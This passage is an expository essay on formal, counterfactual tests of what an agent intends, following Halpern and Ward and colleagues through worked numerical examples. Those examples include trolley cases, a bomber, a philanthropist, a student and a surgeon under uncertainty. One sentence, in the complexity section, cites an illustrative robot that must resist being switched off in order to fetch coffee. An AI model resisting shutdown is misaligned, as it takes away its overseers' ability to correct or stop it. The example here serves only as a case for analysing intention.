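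| Side | The five live | 5 | Yes |
| Side | The one person dies | −1 | No |
| Loop | The trolley hits the one person | 5 − 1 = 4 | Yes |
| Loop | The one person dies without being hit | −1 | No |
| Loop | The trolley stops before the five | 5 | Yes |

The first row shows that the side-track case also has an intended means, which is turning the trolley. If the trolley turned by itself, the rescuer would achieve the same result without the effort of throwing the switch. On the loop, a guaranteed collision also causes the death, and the total is again 4. The death alone, for example from a heart attack while the trolley stays on the main line, subtracts 1 and saves nobody.

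This version doesn't need the penalty for throwing the switch, because a tie is enough to pass. Without the penalty, throwing the switch would be worth 4, and leaving it would also be worth 4 if a collision were guaranteed.

### Whether deleting and guaranteeing come to the same thing

Halpern's paper describes the earlier test as fixing nodes in the influence diagram, but the test in the 2015 text removes them. The description also covers a 2016 manuscript, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues may have changed their method in between. According to Halpern, the two tests give the same results in the standard examples.

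If utilities add up and no outcome affects another, deleting an outcome removes its contribution from both options, and guaranteeing it adds the same contribution to both. Either way, the outcome no longer contributes to the difference between the options' utilities.

The tests can disagree when outcomes interact. In an example with invented numbers, short grass is worth 3 to the woman who mows her lawn on a Sunday morning and wakes her neighbour. The effort of mowing subtracts 1 and her regret at waking him subtracts 0.5, so mowing is worth 1.5. If he is up early and sees that she hasn't mowed, he will mow the lawn for her. One test guarantees that he wakes up whatever she does. She can then stay indoors and let him mow, which is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. That is more than 1.5, so she counts as mowing in order to wake him. This is plainly wrong, since she wasn't trying to get him to do the work,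 and her own mowing left him none to do. The test that deletes the waking gives the right answer. If he sleeps through everything, mowing is worth 2 and staying indoors is worth 0, so she still mows.

The opposite error occurs with a different neighbour, who never mows her lawn but moves his car when he wakes up. If he didn't move it, the mower would hit it with stones, which is worth −5 to her. If we delete the waking, the stones hit the car and mowing is worth 3 − 1 − 5 = −3. She would stay indoors, so waking him counts as intended. If we instead guarantee the waking, staying indoors is worth only −0.5, so she would still mow and waking him counts as a side effect. The second result seems better, because she relies on the noise to wake him and would not mow if it didn't, but she doesn't mow in order to wake him.

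Neither way of cutting the link is reliable in every model, because guaranteeing an outcome can create opportunities the agent never had, and deleting one can create new dangers. If the two methods give different answers, the modeller should check what else the outcome leads to before trusting either.

### Agents with more than one reason

Steps 2 and 4 deal with sets of outcomes, although every verdict in the trolley table came from guaranteeing a single outcome. Halpern uses an example to show why sets are necessary. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is going to eat with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's death is worth nothing, and going to jail is worth −200.

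The example doesn't give the chance of jail, so suppose it is 10%, and that the bomb is certain to kill both Rufus and Sibella. Planting it is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth 100, so Louis would no longer plant the bomb, which means he intends to kill Rufus. If Sibella were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth 0, so he would still plant it, and her death is a side effect.

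Checking the deaths one at a time gives the wrong result if Louis's utilities are changed so that each death is worth 50 and the bomb is still worth 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. The same is true with Rufus and Sibella swapped. This test therefore implies that Louis intended neither death, although he planted the bomb because he wanted both. Guaranteeing both deaths together gives the right result, because staying at home is then worth 100 and Louis would not plant the bomb.

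This is why an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a larger set that passes. But a set can pass because of only some of its members. In the first version of the story, guaranteeing both deaths makes staying at home worth 100, and so does guaranteeing Rufus's death and the broken crockery. Without a further condition, Louis would count as intending to break the plates. The requirement that no smaller set be enough, usually called *minimality*, excludes both the plates and Sibella's death, because Rufus's death is enough by itself.

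The same reasoning applies to Halpern's case in which the one person on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. If those ten lives count for 10, throwing the switch is worth 5 − 1 + 10 − 0.1 = 13.9. Guaranteeing the man's death makes leaving the switch worth −1 + 10 = 9, and guaranteeing the survival of the five makes it worth 5. Neither guarantee alone would change the choice, so testing one outcome at a time would miss the intention to kill. Guaranteeing both makes leaving the switch worth 14, which is more than 13.9. The rescuer therefore intends to save the five and to kill the man as a means of saving the ten, even though his death still has a weight of −1.

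Ward and colleagues keep both conditions in their later definition and illustrate them with Alice, who gives money to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and wants the tax deduction. She wouldn't give for any one of these alone. Giving also puts her on the mailing list for a newsletter. If, to use invented numbers, each benefit is worth 4 and the gift costs 5, giving is worth 7. Keeping the money is worth 4 if one benefit is guaranteed anyway and 8 if any two are, so the smallest sets that pass the test are the three possible pairs. All three benefits are intended because each belongs to at least one of these pairs. The newsletter belongs to none, so it isn't intended.

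Allowing larger sets while requiring them to be minimal has a less obvious consequence. It appears when Louis values Rufus's death at 90 and Sibella's at 10, and the expected disutility of going to jail varies.

| Expected cost of jail | Value of planting the bomb | Staying home, Rufus's death guaranteed | Staying home, Sibella's death guaranteed | Staying home, both guaranteed | Does he intend Sibella's death? |
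|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 10 | 100 | Yes, as part of the pair |
| 20 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 100 | No |
| 95 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 100 | Yes, by itself |

When an action has two welcome outcomes, one of them counts as intended if it was either a sufficient or a necessary reason for the action. When jail has a disutility of 5, Sibella's death alone would have been enough for Louis to plant the bomb. When jail has a disutility of 95, Rufus's death alone would not have been enough, so hers was necessary. In the middle row, her death is neither sufficient nor necessary, so it doesn't count as intended, though Louis welcomes it just as much. This is a reasonable account of acting for a reason, but it means that whether Louis intended to kill Sibella can depend on how good the local police are.

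### What the agent is compared with

A single switch offers only one alternative. When there are more, the modeller has to decide which of them belong in the reference set. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare the chosen policy with all the others, but Halpern gives an example in which this approach fails.

Daniel is a philanthropist who values each school or health clinic he supports at 1. Programme 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each programme has an overhead of 1, and he can also do nothing, which is worth 0. Programme 1 is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 and programme 2 is worth 6, so he chooses programme 1. The table gives the values of programme 2 and of doing nothing when he is guaranteed some of what programme 1 would have achieved.

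| What is guaranteed | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the schools alone is enough, because the value of programme 2 rises to 9. Guaranteeing the clinics alone is not enough, and the set of both is not minimal. The test therefore concludes that Daniel intends to support the schools but not the clinics, which is odd because he cares equally about the two. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools gives a value of 5, guaranteeing the clinics gives 4, and only guaranteeing both reaches 8. The test then concludes that he intends to support both.

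In another of Halpern's examples, a man is choosing between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and both require effort, which subtracts 1. The first would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 in total, over the second, which is worth 6, and having no job, which is worth 0.

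Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Having no job would be worth 5 if the money were guaranteed and 3 if her good opinion were guaranteed. Only guaranteeing both, which gives 8, makes it at least as good as the job he took. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. The second job would be worth 9 if she were going to be impressed anyway, but guaranteeing the money leaves it at 6, because it would have paid him the same amount. Halpern explains that if everyone expected him to take the second job, the money was a given, so it was not part of his aim.

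### Principled or ad hoc?

Halpern addresses the objection that the definition's verdicts depend on a reference set chosen by the modeller. The set of possible actions can be very large, so there are computational reasons to consider only a few. People often compare what they are doing with doing nothing, or with what others expect of them, so the default action is a natural one to include. If the agent actually took the default action, the reference set must contain another action to compare it with. In some cases the set should also include what society regards as the moral choice.

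The last suggestion is based on a rescue example. An agent can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin a new pair of shoes, or save George, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10, the shoes are worth 10.5, and carrying out a rescue subtracts 1. Saving Tom and Jim is worth 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5, and saving George is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent saves George.

If doing nothing were the only alternative in the reference set, keeping the shoes clean would not be an intended outcome, because doing nothing also keeps them clean. Guaranteeing clean shoes leaves the value of doing nothing at 0, while guaranteeing George's life raises it to 10. But if the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, guaranteeing clean shoes makes that option worth 19. The agent then intends both to save George and to keep the shoes clean, which is surely the right result for someone who let an extra person die to avoid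 dirtying their shoes.

It is hard to find a fixed rule that handles both Daniel's case and the rescue. Comparing the action only with the default gives the intuitive answer for Daniel but misses the shoes. Comparing it with every alternative catches the shoes but misses Daniel's clinics. In each case the runner-up is a good option that the agent could have taken, yet we have to leave it out of the comparison for Daniel and include it for the rescue. Halpern can say that saving two people is the moral choice and that programme 2 is not. But then what an agent intended depends partly on a moral standard that the agent may not share, which is awkward if we wanted to know the intention to help decide whether the act was morally permissible.

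The choice of reference set can have more serious consequences in the lorry driver example than in the clinic example. On the muddy day, crossing the field is worth 5 to the driver who wants the crop ruined: 5 for the delivery, 2 for the damage, and −2 for the fuel and mud. Going around is worth 4. If the reference set contains only staying at home, guaranteeing the delivery makes staying at home worth 5, and this tie is enough to count the delivery as intended. Guaranteeing the ruined crop makes staying at home worth only 2, so the damage counts as a side effect. If the reference set contains the harmless road, guaranteeing the ruined crop makes going around worth 4 + 2 = 6, so the damage counts as intended. A modeller who always compared actions with doing nothing would therefore miss the driver's malice on the muddy day.

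Later definitions keep the reference set but don't specify which alternatives belong in it. Ward and colleagues use a set of alternative policies the agent could have followed. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts the test to multiple agents and uses the alternative decisions under consideration. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), the set may contain every action, far fewer, or just one.

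The choice of reference set looks much less arbitrary if we treat the set as part of the question. Daniel's case fits well with Peet's view that an intention always involves a comparison. He chose programme 1 *rather than nothing* for the sake of the schools and the clinics, but he chose it *rather than programme 2* for the sake of the schools alone, since programme 2 would have supported more clinics. Both statements are true. The verdict looked strange because it was about the comparison with programme 2 but sounded as if it were about the comparison with nothing. Likewise, the driver crosses the field rather than stay at home because he wants to make his delivery, and he crosses it rather than go around because he wants to ruin the crop.

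On this view, the modeller should run the test against each alternative separately and report the result of each comparison. The question "did the agent intend the harm?" then no longer has a single answer. Anyone who needs a yes or no has to decide which comparison matters. For harms, the most informative comparison is usually with a less harmful way of getting the same benefit. The choice of comparison can be defended on moral or legal grounds, but it doesn't follow from the agent's utilities.

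Whether an action counts as intended also depends on the list of options from which the reference set comes. Halpern counts an action as intended only if the agent had at least one other option and none was better. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so the seizure is not an intended action. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern treats him as having had no other option at the moment when his hand opened. Someone who obeys an order with a gun to his head does so intentionally if the list includes refusing and being shot, but not if the modeller decides that refusing was not a real option. The model can't determine whether refusing belongs on the list, because the modeller supplies the list.

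### How hard the test is to compute

Checking one set of outcomes is quick, but the number of sets roughly doubles with each added outcome. The loop track has three outcomes in the table (the collision, the death and the stop), which give seven sets to check, while a situation with 20 outcomes has more than a million.

Halpern conjectures that the general problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how hard they are to solve. The first level includes problems such as finding a route that visits every city within a given distance, where a proposed answer is easy to check. At the second level, even checking an answer can be hard, because it means ruling out a huge number of counterexamples. The intention test has this form because *some* set of outcomes must pass while *every* smaller set inside it fails. That form places the problem no higher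 than the second level. Halpern's conjecture is that it is also as hard as any problem at that level, which is what "complete" means.

The conjecture is unproven, but it is plausible because the problem resembles that of deciding whether an event was a cause. Under the definition of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, this also involves finding a set of variables with a property that must hold for many others. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) proves that deciding causation under this definition is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when the cause is a single variable.

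The problem may be much easier in practice. If no more than *k* outcomes need to be held fixed at once, the work grows only as a polynomial of degree *k* in the number of variables. With 20 outcomes, there are 210 sets of at most two to check and 1,350 sets of at most three. Halpern expects *k* to be small because an agent's utility usually depends on few outcomes.

How small *k* can be also depends on the reference set. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that must get beans, work the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off in order to fetch coffee. If the only alternative is doing nothing, guaranteeing the beans alone doesn't help, because the robot still wouldn't make coffee. Doing nothing becomes attractive only when all three outcomes are guaranteed together, so *k* must be at least 3. If the reference set also contains the same plan without the trip for beans, guaranteeing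 the beans is enough, because the robot can skip that step. A larger reference set means more alternatives to evaluate but can reduce the number of outcomes that must be guaranteed together.

We can also rule out some outcomes before doing any arithmetic. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through that outcome to something the agent values. If the trolley rings a bell as it passes over the switch, and nobody cares about the bell, we can rule it out. Ward and colleagues also prove that the diagram alone cannot rule out anything more, because any outcome on such a path would be intended under some numbers. The death on the side track is on such a path, since it leads to the −1, so we need the numbers to show that the rescuer did not throw the switch for its sake.

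## Deciding how finely to describe the outcomes

In the loop-track case, the rescuer intended to hit the man but not to kill him. This result held only because the collision and the death had separate variables. In another version, Halpern uses one variable for both, and the rescuer does intend the death.

### Merging the hit and the death

In the merged model, "the man dies" stands for the whole event, so the arrow to the stopped trolley has to start from the death instead of the collision. If the death is then guaranteed without a throw, the five are saved, and leaving the switch alone is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Throwing it is worth only 3.9, so the death passes the test.

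The rescuer and the track are the same as before, and the two models predict the same results for throwing the switch and for leaving it alone. They differ only in that the merged model cannot represent a death without a collision, such as a heart attack. Merging makes no difference on the side track, because nothing that happens to the man there helps the five. Guaranteeing his death is worth −1 whether or not the hit has its own variable.

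Halpern thinks the merged model is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This fits the idea that the model should show the situation as the agent sees it. But suppose two rescuers are both certain that the man will die, and only one has ever heard of somebody surviving a collision with a train. On Halpern's view, that rescuer intends only to hit the man, while the other intends to kill him. It is hard to believe that their intentions differ this much.

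Adding detail to a model doesn't always change its results. If the modeller adds a step in which the collision slows the trolley and the slowing saves the five, guaranteeing the collision still slows the trolley, so the collision is still intended. The result changes when the modeller splits an outcome in two and assigns the useful effect to one part and the harm to the other. For example, the modeller could split the collision into "the trolley meets something heavy", which stops it, and "a person is struck", which kills him. Guaranteeing only that a person is struck is worth −1, so the rescuer would no longer intend to strike anyone.

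### The student who doesn't intend to get a job

Halpern gives another example, suggested by Sander Beckers, in which the choice of variables hides something the agent wants. A student can study for an exam. Studying has a value of −1 in itself, but it gets her good grades, worth 10, and the grades get her a job, also worth 10. The total is 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't. Intuitively, she intends to get both the grades and the job.

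Guaranteeing the job alone makes not studying worth 10, which is too little to change her choice. Guaranteeing the grades makes it worth 20, because the grades also get her the job. Since the grades are enough by themselves, the pair of grades and job isn't minimal, and the job isn't in any set that passes.

Halpern solves this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her and moving the 10 from the grades to this feeling.

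| What is guaranteed if she doesn't study | Value in the original model | Value with accomplishment added |
|---|---|---|
| The job | 10 | 10 |
| Good grades | 20 | 20 |
| Accomplishment | (not in the model) | 10 |
| Accomplishment and the job | (not in the model) | 20 |

Accomplishment and the job now form a minimal set, so she intends both, and she still intends the grades as a means to them.

The new variable adds detail, but it also changes what the student values. She originally wanted good grades for their own sake, and now she wants them because they lead to a feeling and a job. This is plausible for most students, but the modeller needs a reason to believe it beyond the fact that it gives the right answer.

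Making the job matter more to her doesn't solve the original problem either. If the grades are worth *g* and the job is worth *j*, studying is worth *g* + *j* − 1, and guaranteeing the job makes not studying worth *j*. The job passes by itself only if *g* is at most 1. If the grades alone were worth more than the effort of studying, even a job worth 1,000 would not count as intended.

The same thing can happen with harms. Suppose a man burns down a rival's warehouse because he enjoys seeing it burn and because the fire will ruin the rival. If the fire and the ruin are each worth 10 to him and lighting the fire subtracts 1, the numbers are the same as the student's, and the ruin counts as a side effect. A modeller should therefore be suspicious whenever one thing the agent wants also causes another.

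### The closeness problem

Philosophers faced the question of how to describe outcomes well before anyone built these models. In 1967 Philippa Foot described a party of cavers who let a large man lead the way out. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while water rises behind them, and they have a stick of dynamite. If they blow him up, could they claim that they intended only to clear the opening and that his death was a foreseen side effect?

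With five trapped cavers and the numbers from the trolley case, the death fails the test, as it did in the loop case. If the man died of a heart attack and stayed where he was, the cavers would still be trapped. Foot thought the cavers' claim was ridiculous because the explosion and the death are too close together to separate in this way, but she had no exact criterion for closeness, a difficulty now called the *closeness problem*.

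Jonathan Bennett extended the problem to Terror Bomber, whose plan would work just as well if the children only seemed dead until the war was over. So perhaps he intends only that they seem dead, and their actual deaths are a side effect. If descriptions like this are acceptable, an agent can avoid intending almost any harm, and the doctrine of double effect rules out almost nothing.

Merging outcomes that are certain to occur together would make the cavers intend the death, but it would also make the rescuer in the side-track case intend to kill the man, since turning the trolley is just as certain to kill him. If turning the trolley and killing him become one variable, guaranteeing it without a throw is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the killing counts as intended.

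| Variables used | Is the death intended on the side track? | Is the death intended on the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn, hit and death all separate | No (−1) | No (−1) |
| Hit and death merged | No (−1) | Yes (4) |
| Turn, hit and death merged | Yes (4) | Yes (4) |

Merging by certainty therefore removes the distinction that the models are supposed to draw.

A narrower rule merges two outcomes only if one of them consists in the other. Being blown to pieces is a way of being killed, whereas being hit by a trolley causes injuries from which a person may or may not recover. This rule works well for the cavers. Clearing the opening doesn't consist in killing anyone, but the opening is cleared because the man is blown to pieces. Guaranteeing that he is blown to pieces also clears the opening, so the cavers intend both that and his death. Terror Bomber likewise intends the children's deaths if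 he plans to frighten the enemy by blowing them up. The rule works less well for Thomson's surgeon. Removing a visitor's organs causes his death soon afterwards but doesn't consist in it, so under this rule the surgeon would intend the removal but not the death.

### From intended harm to intended involvement

Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 that the doctrine of double effect should be based on whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something to further a purpose through that involvement, and whether they were harmed as a result, rather than on whether the agent intended the harm. The surgeon uses the visitor's body and the visitor dies, so on his view it makes no difference whether the surgeon also intended the death.

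To apply Quinn's proposal, a modeller looks for any intended outcome that is something happening to the victim. On the loop, that outcome is the collision if the hit and the death have separate variables, and the combined event if they share one. Guaranteeing either outcome is worth 4, so the man's involvement is intended in both models, whereas on the side track it is intended in neither.

On this loop, the heavy thing that the trolley hits is the man, so "the trolley hits something heavy" and "the trolley hits the man" are two variables describing a single event. Saying that the rescuer only needed the trolley to hit something heavy therefore doesn't make hitting the man a side effect. In a variant that John Mikhail has studied, a heavy object on the loop stops the trolley and a man happens to be standing in front of it, so hitting the object and hitting the man are separate events. Guaranteeing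 that the trolley hits the object is worth 5, guaranteeing only that it hits the man is worth −1, and the collision with the man is a side effect.

The cavers are a harder case for Quinn because they don't benefit from the man's presence. By Thomson's test they aren't using him, since they could walk out if he vanished. Quinn still counts removing a person who is in the way as deliberate involvement, but he thinks it is less objectionable than exploiting someone.

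His proposal makes the moral verdict depend less on the choice of variables, but it doesn't solve the closeness problem for anyone who has to know whether the agent intended a *death*, as a court trying a murder charge may need to.

### How people divide up actions

If philosophy doesn't settle which variables to use, a modeller might try to use the ones that ordinary people use. Mikhail represents these with *act trees*, diagrams that arrange descriptions of what an agent did. The descriptions on the trunk lead from a bodily movement through the means to the end, and side effects branch off. An act tree for the loop track looks roughly like this:

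```
saving the five
      |
hitting the man ------ killing the man
      |
turning the trolley
      |
throwing the switch
```

In the side-track case, Mikhail puts both hitting the man and killing him on the side branch. He separates the hit from the death, as Halpern's more detailed model does. He also treats the hit as a wrong in its own right, because the law counts touching someone without consent as battery, so a rule against using battery as a means applies in the loop case whether or not the agent intends the death.

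Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, developed a way to test whether people represent actions as act trees. They used linguistic probes, which are questions about which descriptions of an action are acceptable. For instance, "She saved the five by hitting the man" and "she saved the five by killing the man" put different acts on the tree's trunk. The first of their six studies tested act trees for two classic moral dilemmas, and the answers supported the hypothesis overall. They ran three more studies to explain some surprising findings. In the last two, they applied the method to a less familiar case and argued that it captures people's representations better than a rival approach.

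These results make act trees a reasonable starting point for a model of human judgment, but the trees may not be independent of the moral judgments that the model is supposed to explain. Knobe's *Action trees and moral judgment* reports experiments that appear to show that people's moral judgments change the tree. If people put the death on the trunk *because* they disapprove of the action, a model that uses their tree to predict their disapproval is partly circular.

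Children also take some time to learn that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In an earlier study by Kamawar and Olson, Anne returns some lost keys to a police officer without knowing that he is Cathy's dad. When asked whether Anne meant to give the keys to Cathy's dad, most children under eight wrongly answered yes. The wording may have confused them, since in a sense she did mean to give the keys to that man.

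In *Children's understanding of the subjectivity of intentions*, Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues (2025) designed a task that avoids this ambiguity. They ran two preregistered studies with 246 children aged four to seven, 127 of them in the first. In one type of story, a little pirate wants a coin that he believes is on island B, but another pirate moved it to island A while he was away. A storm comes up, and the little pirate ends up on one of the islands. The children say whether he went there himself or the wind drove him. If he is on island A, the right answer is the wind, because he believed the coin was on B and would have gone there.

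Even with this simpler question, children answered reliably only from about age five or six, so the wording doesn't seem to be the only difficulty. This could help explain the children's mixed answers about the girl in the cookie story. However, the girl knew what would happen, whereas the pirate and Anne both lack a piece of information. Blomberg and colleagues deliberately excluded foreseen side effects, which children may learn to recognise at a different age.

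### Equivalent descriptions and the logic of intention

Anne can intend one description of her action and not the other because she doesn't know that both fit the same man. It is less obvious whether an agent who knows that two descriptions always go together can still intend only one. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that it can. A *hyperintensional* logic can treat two statements differently even if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. Theirs rejects four *closure principles*, rules under which intending A commits an agent to intending B:

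- A logically entails B.
- A necessarily brings B with it, or the agent knows that it does.
- A and B are logically equivalent.
- A and B are necessarily equivalent, or the agent knows that they are.

It is easier to find counterexamples to the rule that people intend everything their intended outcome entails. A patient who has a tooth filled knows that it will hurt but doesn't intend to be in pain. Khaitovich and Özgün give examples against the rules about equivalence, which look safer and say that someone who intends an outcome also intends any equivalent one. In one example, a citizen pays her taxes to stay out of trouble, knowing that the monarch always spends the money on official ceremonies. "Her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are then true in the same situations, but she intends only the first. In another, treatment gives a dental patient a 50% chance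 of keeping his teeth. He intends to keep them with a 50% chance but doesn't intend to lose them with a 50% chance.

Khaitovich and Özgün explain both cases by control. The citizen controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money, and the patient can't remove the remaining risk. Control explains their third example less well. A clerk with a pile of 48 train tickets looks for the one numbered (2;13), because that is what the customer asked for. The clerk knows that the number means platform 2 at 13:00, and controls the platform and time just as fully as the number. They say the clerk doesn't intend the platform or the time because neither is relevant to finding the right ticket.

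This example is aimed at an earlier theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, in which an agent can intend only what helps answer its question about what to do. They represent the question by dividing all possible situations into groups, one for each complete answer. Someone deciding how to get to the station might have one group for the bus, one for the tram and one for walking, and could intend to take either the bus or the tram without choosing between them. But "ticket (2;13)" and "platform 2 at 13:00" describe the same group of situations, so the theory implies that the clerk must intend both or neither.

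Khaitovich and Özgün treat decision problems as basic objects instead, and the model specifies separately which problems each statement helps to solve. An agent intends A if two conditions hold:

1. A is true in every situation in which the agent's intention is fulfilled.
2. A is at least a partial solution to the problem the agent is working on.

The equivalence rules fail if there is even one possible situation in which A and B are both true, and an agent whose problem A helps to solve but B doesn't, because that agent intends A but not B. A restricted rule still holds. If A necessarily brings B with it, the agent intends A, and B also helps to solve the problem, then the agent intends B. The logic also keeps the rules that someone who intends A and intends B intends both together, and that nobody intends both A and its opposite.

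In the loop case, this logic allows the rescuer to intend the collision without intending the death, even if the two are inseparable. The rescuer's problem is how to stop the trolley, and the death doesn't help with that. But the cavers can also say that their problem is how to clear the opening, and that the death doesn't help with that. The logic shows that such claims are consistent but not that they are true, because the modeller still has to specify which problem the agent was working on and which statements help to solve it.

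The counterfactual test works for the tax example only if the modeller treats the payment and the spending as separate variables. Suppose, with invented numbers, that paying is worth −3 to the taxpayer and being prosecuted is worth −10. If the monarch were going to hold the ceremonies with someone else's money, not paying would still be worth −10, so the taxpayer would pay, and the ceremonies count as a side effect. If a single variable stood for "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies", guaranteeing it would mean that someone else had paid her taxes. Doing nothing would then be worth 0, and she would count as intending the whole event. The modeller cannot make a similar separation for the dental patient. A 50% chance of keeping the teeth and a 50% chance of losing them are two values of one variable, so a causal model gives one result for it, however people describe it.

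### Checks for a modeller

Before giving two outcomes separate variables, it helps to describe a concrete situation in which one happens without the other. A man can survive a collision, and he can die without one, so the collision and the death qualify. "The trolley meets something heavy" and "the trolley hits the man" don't qualify on the ordinary loop, but they do if there is a boulder behind him. The situation may be unlikely, but the agent should be able to understand it.

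The modeller should also include the steps by which a harm brings about the agent's goal. A diagram that runs straight from "light the dynamite" to "the opening is clear", with the death on a side branch, omits the step in which the man is blown up, so the cavers can claim that his death was only a side effect. Where the agent values something that also causes another thing it values, as with the student's grades, the modeller should check whether the first keeps the model from identifying the second as intended. One way is to lower the value of the first until it no longer justifies the action by itself, and see whether the second then passes the test for intention.

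It is safest to choose the variables before calculating any verdicts and to use the same ones for every case in a comparison. Otherwise, a modeler could produce almost any contrast between the loop and side-track cases by merging the hit with the death in the first and separating the turn from the hit in the second, without giving a reason.

Where several sets of variables are defensible, the modeller can rerun the test under each. Testing every possible grouping quickly becomes impractical, since four outcomes can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975, but most groupings can be excluded as indefensible, such as one that merges turning the trolley with killing the man. In the loop case, the two serious candidates are to give the hit and the death separate variables or to use one variable for both. The modeller can report that the rescuer intends what happens to the man under either set,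 but intends his death only when one variable covers both. If a rule depends on whether the death is intended, the report should state which set of variables the modeller used and why, because the rescuer's choice and values are the same under both.

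## Handling uncertain outcomes and plans with later steps

In the trolley cases, the agent knows what each choice will lead to, but a surgeon usually doesn't. In one of Halpern's examples, a doctor believes that the only way to save a patient with lung cancer is to remove part of the lung. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The doctor meant to operate, and the operation caused the death, but the doctor plainly did not intend the patient to die.

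Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cure is worth 10 to the surgeon, a death is worth 0 and operating subtracts 1. The operation works 30% of the time, and without it the patient is certain to die. Operating is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, and not operating 0. Now suppose instead that the patient would have the same outcome without the operation as with it. The patient would then recover 30% of the time without surgery, so not operating would be worth 3, and the surgeon would not operate.

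By the 2018 test, the surgeon operates to affect whether the patient lives. This variable has two values, survival and death, so the modeller needs another rule to identify which one the surgeon was aiming at.

### The best foreseen outcome

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues handle uncertainty by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome of the agent's policy by its probability. They call the outcome with the highest product the *best foreseen outcome*. Every node in the diagram takes its value from that outcome before the deletion test sorts those values into intended outcomes and side effects.

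This works for the surgeon with the numbers above, but not if we add 10 to every utility.

| Outcome of operating | Probability | Utility | Product | Utility plus 10 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is cured | 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 | 19 | 5.7 |
| The patient dies | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 9 | 6.3 |

Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change what the surgeon should do. Operating is now worth 12 and not operating 10, so operating is still better by 2. But the best foreseen outcome has changed from the cure to the death, so a surgeon who operates to save the patient now counts as intending to kill him.

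Subtracting a constant from every utility can have the same effect. If the operation worked 95% of the time and we subtracted 10 from each utility, the products would be 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95 for the cure and 0.05 × (−11) = −0.55 for the death. The rule would then pick the death, even though it happens only one time in twenty. Measuring utilities from the worst possible outcome would prevent both errors, but the result could change again if the modeller added a worse outcome to the diagram.

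In the side-track and loop trolley cases, throwing the switch has only one possible result, so the problem of uncertain outcomes doesn't arise. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues focus on a single outcome because efficient planning algorithms often plan only for likely states and replan if something else happens. The best foreseen outcome therefore leaves out backup plans, such as what a surgeon would do if the patient started to bleed.

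### Intending the best value

Halpern's definition avoids multiplying utilities by probabilities in this way. An agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if three conditions hold:

1. The agent intends to affect the variable, according to the test in which we guarantee outcomes.
2. The agent thinks that its action could lead to this value.
3. Of all the values that the agent thinks its action could lead to, this one has the highest expected utility.

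For the surgeon, fixing the patient's fate as a cure is worth 9 and fixing it as a death is worth −1. Adding the same number to both values, such as 10, still leaves the cure higher, so the surgeon intends the cure wherever we set the zero point. The cure's low probability and the patient's death don't change this.

Halpern thinks this fits the ordinary use of "intends" when the action is certain or nearly certain to work. For riskier actions, he worries that the right word is often "hopes". He finds it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or even that a doctor intends to cure a patient who has a 30% chance of complete remission. He adds that someone who hopes for the best outcome may also hope for other good ones. The ticket buyer might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and the doctor with a remission of ten years.

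Other accounts disagree about how likely an intended outcome must be. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, roughly, the agent must have a plan that it believes *will* bring about the outcome. Duff's definition, quoted in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, requires only that the agent want the result, believe that the act *might* bring it about, and act because of that belief. According to Ward and colleagues' summary of his requirements for a legal definition of intent, Hal Ashton also thinks that an intended result need only be foreseeable. Otherwise, people could attempt crimes with a small chance of success and deny that they intended them.

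The weaker requirement seems better for separating means from side effects. A sniper who takes a shot with a one-in-twenty chance of hitting may only hope to kill, but the death is still his reason for firing. The low probability means he lacks control over the result, but it doesn't change why he fired.

### Holding outcomes fixed in some settings

The 2018 definition uses one value for the whole decision, but an agent may want different values in different circumstances. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who tries to lead enemy submarines into minefields by sending them signals about where the mines are. The spy wants the submarines to go east if the mines are in the east and west if they are in the west. Sometimes the signal doesn't get through, and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to go into the minefield, that is a result the spy wanted but did not intentionally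 cause.

To handle such cases, they consider each *setting* separately. A setting is one complete way in which the chance factors outside the agent's control may turn out. Their definition, which they call *subjective intention*, works as follows:

1. Take the policy π that the agent follows and an alternative policy π̂ from the reference set.
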